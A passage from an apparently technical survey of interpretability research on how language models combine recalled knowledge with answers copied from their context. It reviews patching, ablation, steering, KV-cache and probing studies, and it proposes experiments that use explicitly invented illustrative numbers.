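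A large change in Y shows strong copying, but doesn't show weak recall. Suppose recall adds r points to "Stockholm" and copying adds c points to whichever city the context states. If the contributions add up and recall stays the same, the lead of "Stockholm" over "Milan" is:

with "Stockholm" in the context: r + c

with "Milan" in the context: r − c

change: (r + c) − (r − c) = 2c

Swapping the cities would change the lead by the same amount whether recall contributed nothing or 10 points, because the recall term cancels out. Patching between the two runs also leaves recall unchanged if recall depends only on the question, since the question is identical in both.

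In the Sweden example, ATLAS gave "Stockholm" a probability of 0.84 when the context matched its memory, but gave "Milan" 0.95 when the context contradicted it. If recall simply added to copying, we might expect the higher probability in the first case. But this is only one example, and "Milan" may be easier to copy, or the alternatives to it may have been less probable.

The results may also be specific to ATLAS. Farahani and Johansson point out that its training exposed it to documents of varying quality, so it had to learn when to rely on parametric knowledge instead of the documents. They don't know whether ordinary language models switch between the two in the same way.

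### Pushing models towards copying or recall

Farahani and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could control the choice in Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2 1B, none of which has a retrieval system.

They built 7,642 examples in which the context contained a false answer. Some contexts stated it as a fact about the subject, such as a sentence placing Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, in the Americas. Others mentioned the Americas in an unrelated sentence about gardening. The researchers averaged the model's internal states over each kind of context and took the difference:

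v = average with irrelevant context − average with relevant context

They then added αv to the model's state h at a chosen layer and position. A positive α pushed the model towards recall, and a negative α towards copying.

The best results came at about α = −3 for copying and α = +30 for recall, an intervention about ten times as strong. The researchers could make the model copy by intervening at the stated answer, the subject or the last token, with little loss of fluency. They could restore recall only by intervening at the stated answer, and the text became much less fluent.

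Because of these differences, Farahani and colleagues describe copying as easier to induce. But the success rates they report don't fit that description. The table gives the highest share of answers that matched the target on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

| Model | Recall, question first | Copying, question first | Recall, context first | Copying, context first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 34% | 54% | 3% |
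| T5Gemma-2B | 74% | 46% | 70% | 21% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 25% | 15% | 52% | 8% |

The push towards recall succeeded more often in every model, and the gap was larger when the context came first, as it does in the Paris prompt. But the recall and copying tests used different prompts. In the recall tests, the context clearly stated a false answer about the subject. In the copying tests, it was a vague sentence such as "Official logs include the Dublin entry", which does little to suggest "Dublin" as the answer. The results therefore support the claim that restoring recall is more disruptive, but not the claim that it succeeds less often.

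Pushing Gemma2-2B towards recall reduced its later attention to the stated answer and increased its attention to the subject. The model's preference then moved from the stated answer to the remembered one. The contribution of MLP layers also increased slightly, but the statistical evidence for this was weak.

This shows that the model could still recall the answer once the researchers disrupted copying. But, as with a single patch that removes copying, recall might have been active all along or might have started only after the disruption. The loss of fluency doesn't show which happened, because a push strong enough to disrupt copying may damage other computations too.

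Farahani and colleagues also instructed the models to copy the shortest exact answer from the context if it was there, and to use internal knowledge only if the answer was absent or unclear. They acknowledge that favouring copying in this way may have affected the decision they were studying. None of their contexts agreed with the models' internal knowledge.

### Does context switch recall off?

These results may occur because context suppresses recall. If so, the Paris prompt would be a case of preemption, in which only copying contributes to the answer.

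There is some behavioural evidence that models neglect what they know when they have a context. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) checked that six models knew certain facts, then asked questions that required combining one of these facts with new information in the context. For example, the context might say that Z-man was born on Earth, and the question ask for the shape of the planet where he was born.

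On biology questions of this kind, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 24% of the time without context and 63% of the time with it. When the context supplied both facts, the model chose "unknown" less than 0.1% of the time, so it could combine the facts but had difficulty using the one from memory.

The model may still have had access to the fact, because the share of "unknown" answers fell back to 24% when the researchers told it that the context was insufficient and that it should use its own knowledge. At least part of the model's neglect of its own knowledge seems to come from how it interprets the task. OpenAI's o1 showed the opposite pattern, choosing "unknown" less often with context (46%) than without it (66%).

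Cheng and colleagues found that models also neglected known facts when the context was conflicting or irrelevant. They left agreeing contexts out of their main results because the models performed consistently with or without them. One would expect this whether recall remained active or copying replaced it completely.

### Masking the context revives recall

In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) looked for suppression inside vision-language models, which take both images and text. Each prompt contained a false statement about a person, building or artwork, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo". The question then either named the same thing or showed a picture of it. For each model, the researchers kept only cases where it could recognise the picture and answered correctly without the false statement.

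Most of the models answered from memory more often when the question used a picture. Gemma-3-12B, for example, gave the remembered country for 83% of buildings shown in pictures, but only 2% of those named in text. The gap varied greatly between models and types of question.

To explain it, the researchers studied Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Ministral-3-8B. They measured how strongly each model preferred the remembered answer to the stated one:

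M = log P(remembered answer) − log P(stated answer)

They first removed the output of MLP layers, five layers at a time, at the position of the person, building or artwork in the question. This moved the models towards the stated answer with pictures, but made much less difference with names. The MLP layers therefore seemed to promote the remembered answer mainly for pictures.

The two possible explanations were that recall is always weaker for names and that the context suppresses it. To test these, the researchers stopped the name's tokens from attending to the context in every layer from the first to a chosen later one. The last position could still attend to the context, so the model could still copy the stated answer.

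Masking the context moved M strongly towards the remembered answer for names, but only slightly for pictures. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the MLP outputs at the name fixed to their values from the unmasked run, most of the shift disappeared. So the mask had worked largely by changing those outputs, as the suppression hypothesis predicts.

M can rise because the remembered answer gains support or because the stated answer loses it. The mask might have weakened the stated answer by stopping the MLP layers at the name from passing on "Tokyo" from the context. But removing these layers without the mask had little effect for names. If they had been an important source of support for "Tokyo", removing them should have moved the model more clearly towards the remembered answer.

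Paraselli and colleagues think that suppression does not occur with pictures because the models need more layers to identify what a picture shows. By then, the MLP layers have already retrieved the fact. When the researchers inserted the picture's representation from a later layer into the first layer, the models answered from memory less often, at a rate close to that for names.

Replacing the name in the false context with a picture reversed the effect. Models then answered from memory more often when the question used a name. Suppression therefore seems to depend on the model recognising early that the context and question are about the same thing. This should be easy on the Paris prompt because both use the word "France".

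The effect did not appear for birth years, where removing the MLP layers did not move the models towards the stated answer, whether the question used a name or a picture. For the other facts, the effect is the strongest evidence among these studies that context can weaken recall itself rather than only outweigh it.

### From conflict to agreement

Paraselli and colleagues used only contexts that contradicted the remembered answer. They showed suppression under conflict, so applying their result to prompts where the context and memory agree is an inference.

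Whether the inference holds depends on what triggers suppression. Paraselli and colleagues describe the model as detecting a conflict. To do that, it would have to compare the stated answer with something from its weights, so recall would have to begin before suppression could. On the Paris prompt, there would be no conflict, and recall could continue.

But any statement about the subject, true or false, might trigger suppression. "The capital of France is Paris" would then suppress recall just as "The capital of France is London" does. The masking experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it removes everything the name's tokens could get from the context, not just the contradiction. The neglect that Cheng and colleagues found with irrelevant contexts fits the second possibility better, but they measured only answers.

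*Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025) also provides some evidence against a general switch. It identified one direction in a model's internal states for parametric knowledge and another for context. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B, the states aligned more with the parametric direction when the context agreed with the model's knowledge, and more with the context direction when they conflicted. However, the two alignment scores are shares that add up to 1, so a larger parametric share could reflect a weaker context signal rather than stronger recall.

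Results can vary widely even among conflict prompts. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies. In one, models kept the remembered answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in a passage. In the other, models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence in the passages. If a better-written passage can make models rely so much less on memory, removing the contradiction may also change how much they rely on it.

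| Study | Models | Did the sources agree? | What the researchers changed | Result | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, Phi-2 | Yes, for facts the model knew | Restored states at the subject; blocked attention to it | Much smaller effects with context | Whether recall weakened or copying hid its contribution |
| Farahani and Johansson | ATLAS | Yes, before the swap | Swapped the stated answer and patched states | Answer tokens and middle MLP layers drove copying | How much recall contributed before the swap |
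| Farahani and colleagues | Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B, OLMo-2 1B | No | Pushed states towards copying or recall | Recall needed a stronger push and cost more fluency | Whether recall was active before the push |
| Cheng and colleagues | Six models, including Llama 3.1 70B and o1 | Not in the main results | Varied the context and instructions | Models often neglected facts they knew | Whether an agreeing context has the same effect |
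| Paraselli and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Ministral-3-8B | No | Masked attention from the name to the context | Recall revived, largely through MLP layers | Whether suppression requires a conflict |
| Islam and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 9B, Mistral 7B | In some cases | Compared states along two learned directions | Closer to the parametric direction under agreement | Whether recall affected the answer |

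## Which experiments could show that both routes were at work?

Ghosh and colleagues learned little from blocking recall, because the model could still copy the answer. When Farahani and Johansson swapped the stated city, the recall term cancelled out, so they learned nothing about recall. A better experiment would measure each route with the other absent, then determine what the recall route does when both are available. The parts of this experiment come from published methods, but the combination is a proposal, and the numbers that illustrate it are invented.

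### Four prompts

The experimenter starts with four prompts, one for each combination of whether the model knows the fact and whether the prompt states the answer. For a fact the model can't know, the experimenter uses the capital of "Veldania", an invented country.

| | Answer stated | Answer not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Fact known | "The capital of France is Paris. Q: What is the capital of France? A:" | "The climate of France is mild. Q: What is the capital of France? A:" |
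| Fact unknown | "The capital of Veldania is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Veldania? A:" | "The climate of Veldania is mild. Q: What is the capital of Veldania? A:" |

In all four, the experimenter measures the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of one fixed rival, such as "London". In the partly redundant example from earlier, this difference is 7 when the model can both recall the answer and copy it from the prompt, 4 with recall alone, 6 with copying alone and 0 with neither.

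These scores show that each route can produce "Paris" by itself, and that knowing the fact adds 1 point when the answer is already in the prompt (7 instead of 6). On a probability scale, this difference would be almost invisible, because "Paris" would rise from 99.75% to 99.91%.

The 1 point need not come from recall, though. France and Veldania differ in other ways, and a model may copy a statement more easily when it is about a familiar country. The sentence about Veldania also contradicts a fact the model has learned, that Paris is in France, even though Veldania never appeared in its training data. Using many facts, including real ones that the model gets wrong, would reduce these problems but not remove them.

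### Blocking one route, then both

Next, the experimenter blocks each route. To block copying, they stop every later token from attending to the stated "Paris" in any layer. Blocking attention only from the last position isn't enough, because that position could still get "Paris" through a token in between.

Recall is harder to block because different models retrieve facts in different places. If a model retrieves them in the MLP layers at the country's name, the experimenter can replace those layers' outputs at both mentions of "France" with their outputs at "Veldania" in the prompt that states the answer. That prompt names Veldania in both sentences, so the copying heads should still be able to match the question to the right sentence.

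Both blocks act on where information comes from, so the experimenter doesn't have to sort heads into "memory heads" and "context heads". Li and colleagues found that heads can switch roles, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) interprets this to mean that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

If the blocks work perfectly, the leads would be:

| Prompt | Nothing blocked | Recall blocked | Copying blocked | Both blocked |
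|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, stated | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Known, not stated | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Unknown, stated | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown, not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows test whether the blocks work as intended. Blocking recall should remove all 4 points when recall is the only source, and none of the 6 points when copying is the only source. If it lowered the 6 points to 5, it would also be damaging copying, and the 1-point drop on the agreement prompt would no longer be evidence of recall.

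The experimenter should also repeat each block on the same number of randomly chosen components in similar layers. If these random ablations also cause a 1-point drop, the drop from blocking recall is probably general damage. The joint block needs its own control, with as many random components as both blocks together, because the damage from any two ablations may compound. Random components usually matter less than chosen ones, so it would help to add control groups whose ablation does a similar amount of damage, as Gong and colleagues did for their backup heads.

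### Patching and ablation at the same site

The recall block replaces activations, while other blocks delete them. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) showed with small transformers that replacing and deleting can give very different results at the same place.

Each network received three pairs of tokens, each made up of a key and its value, and then had to give the value for one of the keys. The prompt showed either that key or a substitute that the network had to decode first, and a marker indicated which. The right answer was the same in both cases.

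In one network, Khemais patched the output of the first MLP layer from a run with one marker into a run with the other. This switched the network to the wrong reading of the key on 85% of test pairs. Khemais then edited the weights feeding that site to remove the directions in which the two kinds of run differed, and the network still answered 57% of the questions correctly. This ablation makes the site look only partly necessary, even though the patching result makes it look decisive.

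The explanation is simple if contributions add up:

effect of patching = contribution in the donor run − contribution in the receiving run

effect of ablation = −(contribution in the receiving run)

In an example from the paper, the sign of a score decides the answer. Two components each contribute −0.5 to a score of −1, and in the donor run each contributes +1. Patching one component raises the score by 1.5, to +0.5, which changes the answer. Deleting one raises it by only 0.5, to −0.5, so the answer stays the same.

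The pattern that Khemais presents as a sign of redundancy would also occur with a single component if a constant supplied the other −0.5, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that a second component is available as a backup. In the network with the 85% result, the search had found only one site that was enough to change the reading.

The first formula also explains why, in the earlier example, patching the copying heads from a "London" prompt had an effect of 12 points, twice the 6 points they contributed to "Paris".

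Another of the small networks shows why the experimenter should record the answers as well as the scores. Removing part of one head's output made the network decode keys that needed no decoding, on 93% of the relevant inputs. Removing part of the same layer's MLP output as well caused the opposite error, and the network read 97.7% of the substitutes without decoding them.

It is unclear how common this disagreement is in larger models. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, looked for it in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. It appeared in most of the five cases tested but was weak or absent in at least one.

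### Reading joint damage

Once the experimenter has blocked each route alone and both together, they can calculate:

excess damage = damage from both blocks − (damage from blocking recall + damage from blocking copying)

On the agreement prompt in the table, this is 7 − (1 + 3) = 3. Damage greater than the sum suggests parallel routes that can each compensate for the loss of the other. Blocking recall does 1 point of damage when copying is intact, but 4 points when copying is already blocked.

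If removing both components does less damage than the sum of their separate effects, this can mean that they work in series, with one feeding the other. A model might use stored information about France to choose which word to copy, as in the mixed strategy that Singh and colleagues found in small transformers. Suppose the lead is 6 and removing either component reduces it to 0. The single effects add up to 12, but removing both lowers the lead by only 6 because the first removal already eliminates it, so the excess is −6.

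Vaidyanathan and colleagues found such shortfalls on the name task in GPT-2 small. They paired heads that help detect the repeated name with heads that steer the model away from it. In all 36 pairs, removing both heads did less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, by 0.004 to 0.503 points. The backup head L10H2 showed the opposite pattern, mattering more once the name movers were removed.

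A shortfall can also come from a floor, where the measure can't fall any further. Suppose two weak routes together give "Paris" a lead of 1 logit, blocking either route lowers the lead to −0.5, and blocking both lowers it to −2. The losses are 1.5, 1.5 and 3 logits, so the effects of the two routes add up. But if we only count whether the model says "Paris", blocking either route already removes the answer, and blocking the other as well makes no further difference. The routes then look as if they were in series.

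A third explanation for a shortfall is that some components may go from helping to harming once others are removed, as the heads outside the name circuit did in GPT-2 small. This made the joint damage about 2.5 points smaller than the sum of the separate damages, although the lead had not reached a floor and the two groups are not simply in series.

An excess is ambiguous too. In the fully redundant example, the ceiling and the switch both give an excess of 6 − (0 + 2) = 4. Joint damage can therefore show that recall can compensate when copying is damaged, but not that recall was active in the intact run.

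### The case of the medical models

A recent experiment shows how easily researchers can draw the reverse of the correct conclusion from joint damage. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) searched models trained on medical questions for individual MLP neurons that helped the models choose the right option in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the right option minus the highest logit among the wrong options.

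In an additional check on six models, they removed attention heads, the selected neurons, and then both together. The largest effects were in AlphaMed-8B, a medical model with eight billion parameters:

| Removed | Fall in margin |
|---|---|
| Attention heads | 5.557 |
| MLP neurons | 2.071 |
| Sum of the two | 7.628 |
| Both together | 5.822 |

Removing both the heads and the neurons did 1.806 less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Shreyas and colleagues call this "redundancy", meaning that the heads and neurons overlap.

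The result is evidence against redundancy, if redundancy means that one group can replace the other. A backup becomes more important when the component it backs up is gone. But the damage from removing the neurons was 2.071 with the heads in place and only 0.265 (5.822 − 5.557) after the heads had been removed. We would expect this overlap in damage if the neurons mostly processed information that the heads supplied.

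A floor effect seems less likely. In another test on the same model, disrupting 32 neurons lowered the margin by 3.198, or 11.6% of its average, so the average was about 27.6. If the joint experiment used similar questions, the right option was still about 22 points ahead after both ablations. This comparison is rough. Disrupting those 32 neurons lowered the margin more than removing the neurons did in the joint experiment, so the two tests may have differed in their questions or method.

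The final normalisation could also produce the shortfall. If the heads and neurons did not interact, removing both would have lowered the margin from 27.6 to about 20.0, but it fell only to 21.8. If removing both shrank the normalisation scale s by about 8%, and removing either alone did not, that would account for the difference.

Shreyas and colleagues could tell some of these explanations apart by removing the heads and then recording the neurons' activity. The neurons' support for the right option should fall if they depend on the heads, and stay the same or rise if they are a backup.

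The paper acknowledges that the result is also a single unreplicated measurement with no estimate of how much it would vary. In the other five models, the joint damage differed from the sum by between −0.360 and +0.248, and Shreyas and colleagues don't interpret those figures. Even a replicated result wouldn't be about recall and copying, because attention heads take part in recall and MLP layers can process copied answers.

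### Dividing the credit

An experimenter who wants a single number for each route's share can use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. To calculate it, the experimenter adds the routes in every possible order and averages each route's contribution.

For the partly redundant example, this gives:

recall = ((4 − 0) + (7 − 6)) / 2 = 2.5

copying = ((6 − 0) + (7 − 4)) / 2 = 4.5

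In the fully redundant example, where the lead with both is 6:

recall = ((4 − 0) + (6 − 6)) / 2 = 2

copying = ((6 − 0) + (6 − 4)) / 2 = 4

The shares always add up to the full gain, and the rule treats both routes alike. With two routes, each share is the average of that route's denoising and noising effects, so it adds no information beyond those experiments.

The rule also gives recall 2 points in a model where copying had switched it off, even though recall contributed nothing to the intact run. Recall gets credit because one of the two orders adds it before copying, when it raises the score by 4. The Shapley value can't distinguish the ceiling from the switch because it depends only on the four scores, which are the same for both. It reasonably summarises what the routes can do in different combinations, but it doesn't measure what each did on the agreement prompt.

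### The transplant test

To find out what recall was doing on the agreement prompt, the experimenter has to take something from the intact run itself. The transplant test does this as follows:

1. Find the recall sites, using prompts that don't state the answer. These might be the heads that carry information from "France" to the last position.
2. Run the agreement prompt without changing anything, and save what those heads write at the last position.
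3. Run the prompt about Veldania's climate, where neither source can give "Paris".
4. Insert the saved outputs into the same heads in that run, and measure the lead of "Paris" over "London".

The recipient prompt contains no statement to copy and no country whose capital the model knows, so if "Paris" becomes the top answer, it must have come from the transplant. That would mean the recall sites carried information favouring "Paris" in the intact run. If the transplant has no effect, they probably didn't.

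The test separates cases that blocking could not. In the fully redundant example, the lead of "Paris" after the transplant would depend on the model as follows:

| Source of the transplanted outputs | Ceiling | Suppressor | Copying switches recall off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, stated (the agreement prompt) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Known, not stated | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unknown, stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is a check that the method works. If outputs from a run in which the model must have recalled "Paris" don't restore it, then a failure with the agreement prompt is uninformative. As further controls, outputs from an agreement prompt about Japan should produce "Tokyo" instead of "Paris", and outputs from randomly chosen heads should have very little effect. The experimenter should also insert the outputs at their original strength. Kahardipraja and colleagues usually amplified theirs when they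 transplanted facts about John Steinbeck, which can show that heads are able to carry a fact but not how much they carried in a given run.

It also matters where the experimenter transplants activations. If the experimenter transplants the MLP outputs at "France", the heads in the recipient run still have to carry the information to the last position. A success would show that the fact was available at "France", but it would not show that the heads in the intact run used it. Transplanting the heads' outputs at the last position avoids this problem.

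Even then, a later component may have discarded the information in the intact run. The test can show that, while copying was also in place, recall delivered enough support for "Paris" to produce that answer in another run. To show that this support changed the score, the experimenter would still need to see the score drop when only recall is blocked, as it did from 7 to 6 in the partly redundant example. In the ceiling case there is no such drop, so the transplant is the evidence that both routes were active, provided that a similar transplant of the copying heads' outputs also succeeds.

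Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) ran the closest published experiment, in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*. They varied how authoritative a claim's source seemed while keeping the claim the same. They estimated directions in the model's activations that represented authority, using prompts where the context agreed with the model's knowledge. Then, on prompts where the two conflicted, they swapped the activation values along those directions between a high-authority and a low-authority version of the same prompt.

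The exchange reproduced 30% to 68% of the effect of authority on which source the Qwen, Llama and OLMo models followed. Matched controls reproduced almost none of it. Because the exchanged values came from real runs, the exchange gives better evidence about what the models normally use than pushing them along a direction by an arbitrary amount.

But a direction that Shih and colleagues learned on one task closed only 9% of the gap on another, compared with 57% for a direction learned on the same task. So recall sites found on questions about capitals may not work for birthplaces. The experiment also tested what makes a model choose one source over the other, not whether both contributed when they agreed.

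### When the recall sites have read the answer

The main confound in the transplant test is the leak described earlier. The vector at the second "France" may already contain the "Paris" stated in the context, and the transplant would then succeed by moving a copied answer.

The third row of the table is a partial check for this. The model's weights don't store Paris as the capital of Veldania, so if the recall heads' outputs on that prompt favour "Paris" after a transplant, the information must have leaked from the context. A result of 0 is reassuring, but the amount of leakage may differ for France.

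One remedy is to stop the question's tokens from attending to the stated "Paris" while saving the outputs. But this changes the run, and Paraselli and colleagues revived recall by masking attention to the context. If copying had switched recall off, the mask might switch it on again, and the transplant would succeed even though recall was off in the intact run. A failure after masking would be more informative, since it would suggest that recall was weak even without the stated answer's influence.

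It may be better to put the question first, as in "Q: What is the capital of France? Context: The capital of France is Paris. A:". Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so no token before the stated "Paris", including both mentions of "France", can contain information copied from it.

The vectors at those tokens are then exactly the same as they would be if the context continued with "London" instead. So the stated answer can't have weakened the lookup at "France", but the last position may not use the lookup's result. To test whether it does, the experimenter can split each head's output by position, as Chughtai and colleagues did, and transplant only the part that comes from tokens before the stated "Paris". The context can change how much attention those tokens get, but any information there that favours "Paris" comes from the weights.

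The result applies only to prompts with the question first. Farahani and colleagues found large differences between the two orders when they pushed models towards copying or recall, so a model that uses both routes in one order may not use both in the other.

### Changing what the model knows

The France and Veldania prompts differ in wording as well as in what the model knows about each country. An experimenter could avoid the difference in wording by keeping the prompt the same and changing the model's weights.

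*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that makes this possible. The researchers finetuned four pretrained models (versions of Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-2 XL and Gemma), training them further on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films. They then ran each pretrained model on prompts like "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with", but used the finetuned weights at selected tokens.

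A graft leaves the incoming vector alone and changes only what the model computes from it, whereas activation patching overwrites a vector and everything earlier layers had put into it.

Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Using the finetuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token worked almost as well as using them everywhere. Using them everywhere except those two places gave almost no correct answers. In some models and with some sentence forms, either place alone was enough for good performance.

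The paper calls the process at the actor's name "enrichment" and the process at the last token "recall". Both retrieve facts from the weights, so both belong to the recall route. The experiments show that this route can have two pathways, either of which may be enough. An experimenter who blocks only the MLP layers at "France" could miss the other pathway.

The pathway at the last token depended on the MLP layers near the end of the network and on the matrix that converts the attention heads' outputs into an update to the residual stream. Leaving out this matrix lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3, according to Nief's own summary of the work.

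The same pattern appeared when Nief and colleagues finetuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 films released after the model, although each pathway alone was weaker. All these tests show which pathways are enough to produce an answer, but if either is enough alone, they don't show which of them the fully finetuned model used.

None of the test prompts stated the answer, so the experiments did not directly test copying. But the method would fit the four-prompt design well. The experimenter could train one copy of a model on an invented fact and another copy on sentences of the same form about other facts. Nief and colleagues used a similar pair of models to separate knowledge of a fact from familiarity with the task. Both copies would then receive the same prompts, with and without the answer.

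If the right answer leads by 6 in the copy of the model that doesn't know the fact and by 7 in the copy that does, the extra point can't come from a more familiar name or a different sentence. Replacing the first copy's weights with the second's at the subject's name or the last token, with the stated answer still in the prompt, would then show where the extra point comes from.

The two copies of the model may still differ in how well they copy, which the experimenter could check with facts that neither has learned. Grafted models also sometimes gave most of the probability to common words such as "the", perhaps because mixing the weights made their predictions less certain. And a fact that a model has just learned from a few thousand similar sentences may not be stored or used in the same way as the capital of France.

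## Do internal states record the source when the answer is the same?

An experimenter has to know where in the model recall and copying happen before blocking either route or transplanting its outputs. A simpler method might work if the model's internal states record where an answer came from, because a classifier could then read the source from the vectors that produce the answer "Paris".

An internal state that records the source might encode whether the answer was available in the context, whether the model used the context, or a mixture of the two. If the prompt states that Paris is the capital of France, the answer is available in the context, but the model uses the context only if copying contributes to its answer.

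Availability and use are usually correlated, because a model can't copy an answer that isn't in the prompt and often copies one that is. On an agreement prompt, however, the answer is always available, but copying might contribute all, some or none of the support for "Paris". A signal that encodes only availability would be the same in all of these cases.

### Asking the model for its source

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what four OLMo and Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, report about the source of their answers. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then had to say whether the answer came from "context" or "knowledge". After the document "The capital of France is Paris", a model would answer "Paris" and report "context". After a sentence about melting snow, it would also answer "Paris" but report "knowledge".

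To find out what these reports depend on, the researchers edited the model's key-value (KV) cache. Each attention layer computes a key and a value for every token, and the cache stores them so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. When the model processes a later token, the keys help determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and the values are the information being weighted. Keys and values depend on the preceding text, so the word "France" in the question has different cache entries after different documents.

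The researchers made their edits after the model answered but before they asked it about the source. They considered three explanations for the model's reports about the source. The model might look at the document again, check the answer against its own knowledge, or read a trace it left in the cache while answering.

To test whether the model looks at the document again, they deleted or replaced the document's entries and kept those for the question and answer. For example, they let a model answer "Paris" after an irrelevant document, then swapped in a document stating that Paris is the capital. These edits changed no reports in any of the four models, although the models could quote the replacement documents.

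They then copied the cached question and answer from one run into another that had the same question and answer but a different document. Every report changed to match the run that supplied the cache, and none changed when the cache came from a run with the same kind of document. Since the answer was the same in both runs, the reports can't have depended only on whether the answer fitted the models' stored knowledge.

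These figures cover only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and the expected report before any edit. In most conditions, at least 92% of runs passed this filter, but only about 81% passed for the smallest model with irrelevant documents. The results were almost as clear with Wikipedia paragraphs, where 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the transplanted cache.

The models therefore leave a trace while answering, and their later reports depend on it. But the filter kept a run with a true document only if the model reported "context", and the model had no option to report both sources. The researchers also told the models to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what the models knew, and otherwise to answer from their own knowledge. A model could give all the expected reports by tracking whether the document was relevant, even if recall had contributed to every answer.

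### What the trace encodes

In three of the four models, transplanting only the question's cache changed 75% to 100% of reports, while transplanting only the answer's changed at most 3%. The researchers counted everything between the document and the answer as part of the question, including the position where the model predicts the answer's first token. The effect might therefore come from a record of availability, formed before the model began to answer, or from a record of use, formed as it predicted that token.

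Afendulev and colleagues also looked for a direction in the cache that controls the reports of the two smaller models. For each layer, they calculated:

d = average value after a document that states the answer − average value after an irrelevant document

They then added αd to the cached values or subtracted it. At α = 3, this changed every report in both models, except for 1.1% of the smaller OLMo model's reports on true documents. Random directions of the same size changed at most 1.1% of reports. At α = 1, which matches the average difference between real runs, the effect was much weaker, and no reports changed in four of the eight combinations of model and document type.

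The researchers didn't need larger pushes once they edited the keys as well as the values. When they copied only the components of the keys and values along the fitted directions from one run to another, without amplifying them, 97.9% of the OLMo model's reports changed, as did all of the Qwen model's. When they transplanted the whole cache but kept the recipient's own components along those directions, at most 1.1% of reports changed. The directions therefore capture nearly everything in the transplant that affects the report.

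This doesn't settle what they encode. In the runs used to derive d, one document stated the answer and the other did not, so the runs differed in whether the answer was available in the document and probably also in whether the model used it. The researchers acknowledge that this contrast does not separate availability from use.

They tried to get closer in a follow-up that kept the document fixed. The document always stated a false answer, such as "Tokyo" for the capital of France. One instruction told the model to trust the document, and another warned that it might be wrong. The researchers kept cases in which the model answered "Tokyo" under the first instruction and "Paris" under the second. Availability was the same, but the model had used a different source. To remove the general effect of the instructions, they subtracted the same difference measured with irrelevant documents:

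d_fixed = (false document, trust − false document, distrust) − (irrelevant document, trust − irrelevant document, distrust)

They added or subtracted both kinds of direction at α = 3, editing only the values cached for the answer. The table shows the share of reports that changed.

| Document and change in report | OLMo, different documents | OLMo, fixed document | Qwen, different documents | Qwen, fixed document |
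|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fact: "context" to "knowledge" | 37.5% | 30.7% | 23.9% | 77.3% |
| False fact: "context" to "knowledge" | 72.1% | 72.1% | 85.2% | 100% |
| Irrelevant fact: "knowledge" to "context" | 67.2% | 37.7% | 3.7% | 2.5% |

d_fixed, a direction from runs with the same document, can therefore also change reports, even on agreement prompts, where the document is true. This is some evidence that the trace contains more than availability. However, the runs behind d_fixed ended in different answers, and only "Tokyo", not "Paris", matched the document, so the direction may encode whether the answer matches the document. On an agreement prompt, the answer always matches, however much recall contributes. The researchers leave the question open.

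The trace may also affect the answer itself. The researchers put a false document in the prompt, gave instructions that favoured one source, and steered the model towards the other along the original value directions while it was still answering. Steering towards memory switched the source of 71% of the OLMo model's answers and 51% of the Qwen model's, and steering towards the document switched 85% and 73%. Steering along random directions switched at most 4.1%, except in the test of steering OLMo towards the document, where it switched 24%.

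*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for self-reports, requiring the decision and the report to share internal computation. The steering result suggests such a link when the sources conflict. When they agree, the report would have to be linked to how much recall and copying each add to "Paris", which Afendulev and colleagues did not measure.

### Training a probe to read the source

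Instead of asking the model, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal states. A simple probe calculates:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is an internal state, w and b are numbers the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a probability. The meaning of that probability depends on how the researchers labelled the examples.

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) labelled each run on a conflict prompt as contextual if the model repeated the prompt's false answer and parametric if it gave the remembered one. They trained probes on some kinds of relation and tested them on others. The best accuracy across four models was 87%, in Pythia-1.4B. As a control, they trained probes on the first token of the prompt, which comes before the false answer, and accuracy fell to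 about 50%, the level of guessing.

These labels don't exist for agreement prompts, where the two answers are the same. Tighidet and colleagues left such cases to future work.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided conflict between sources by making sure only one had the answer. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B could name an entity in each passage without seeing it. They used three kinds of test question and counted the entity as known if the model passed any of them.

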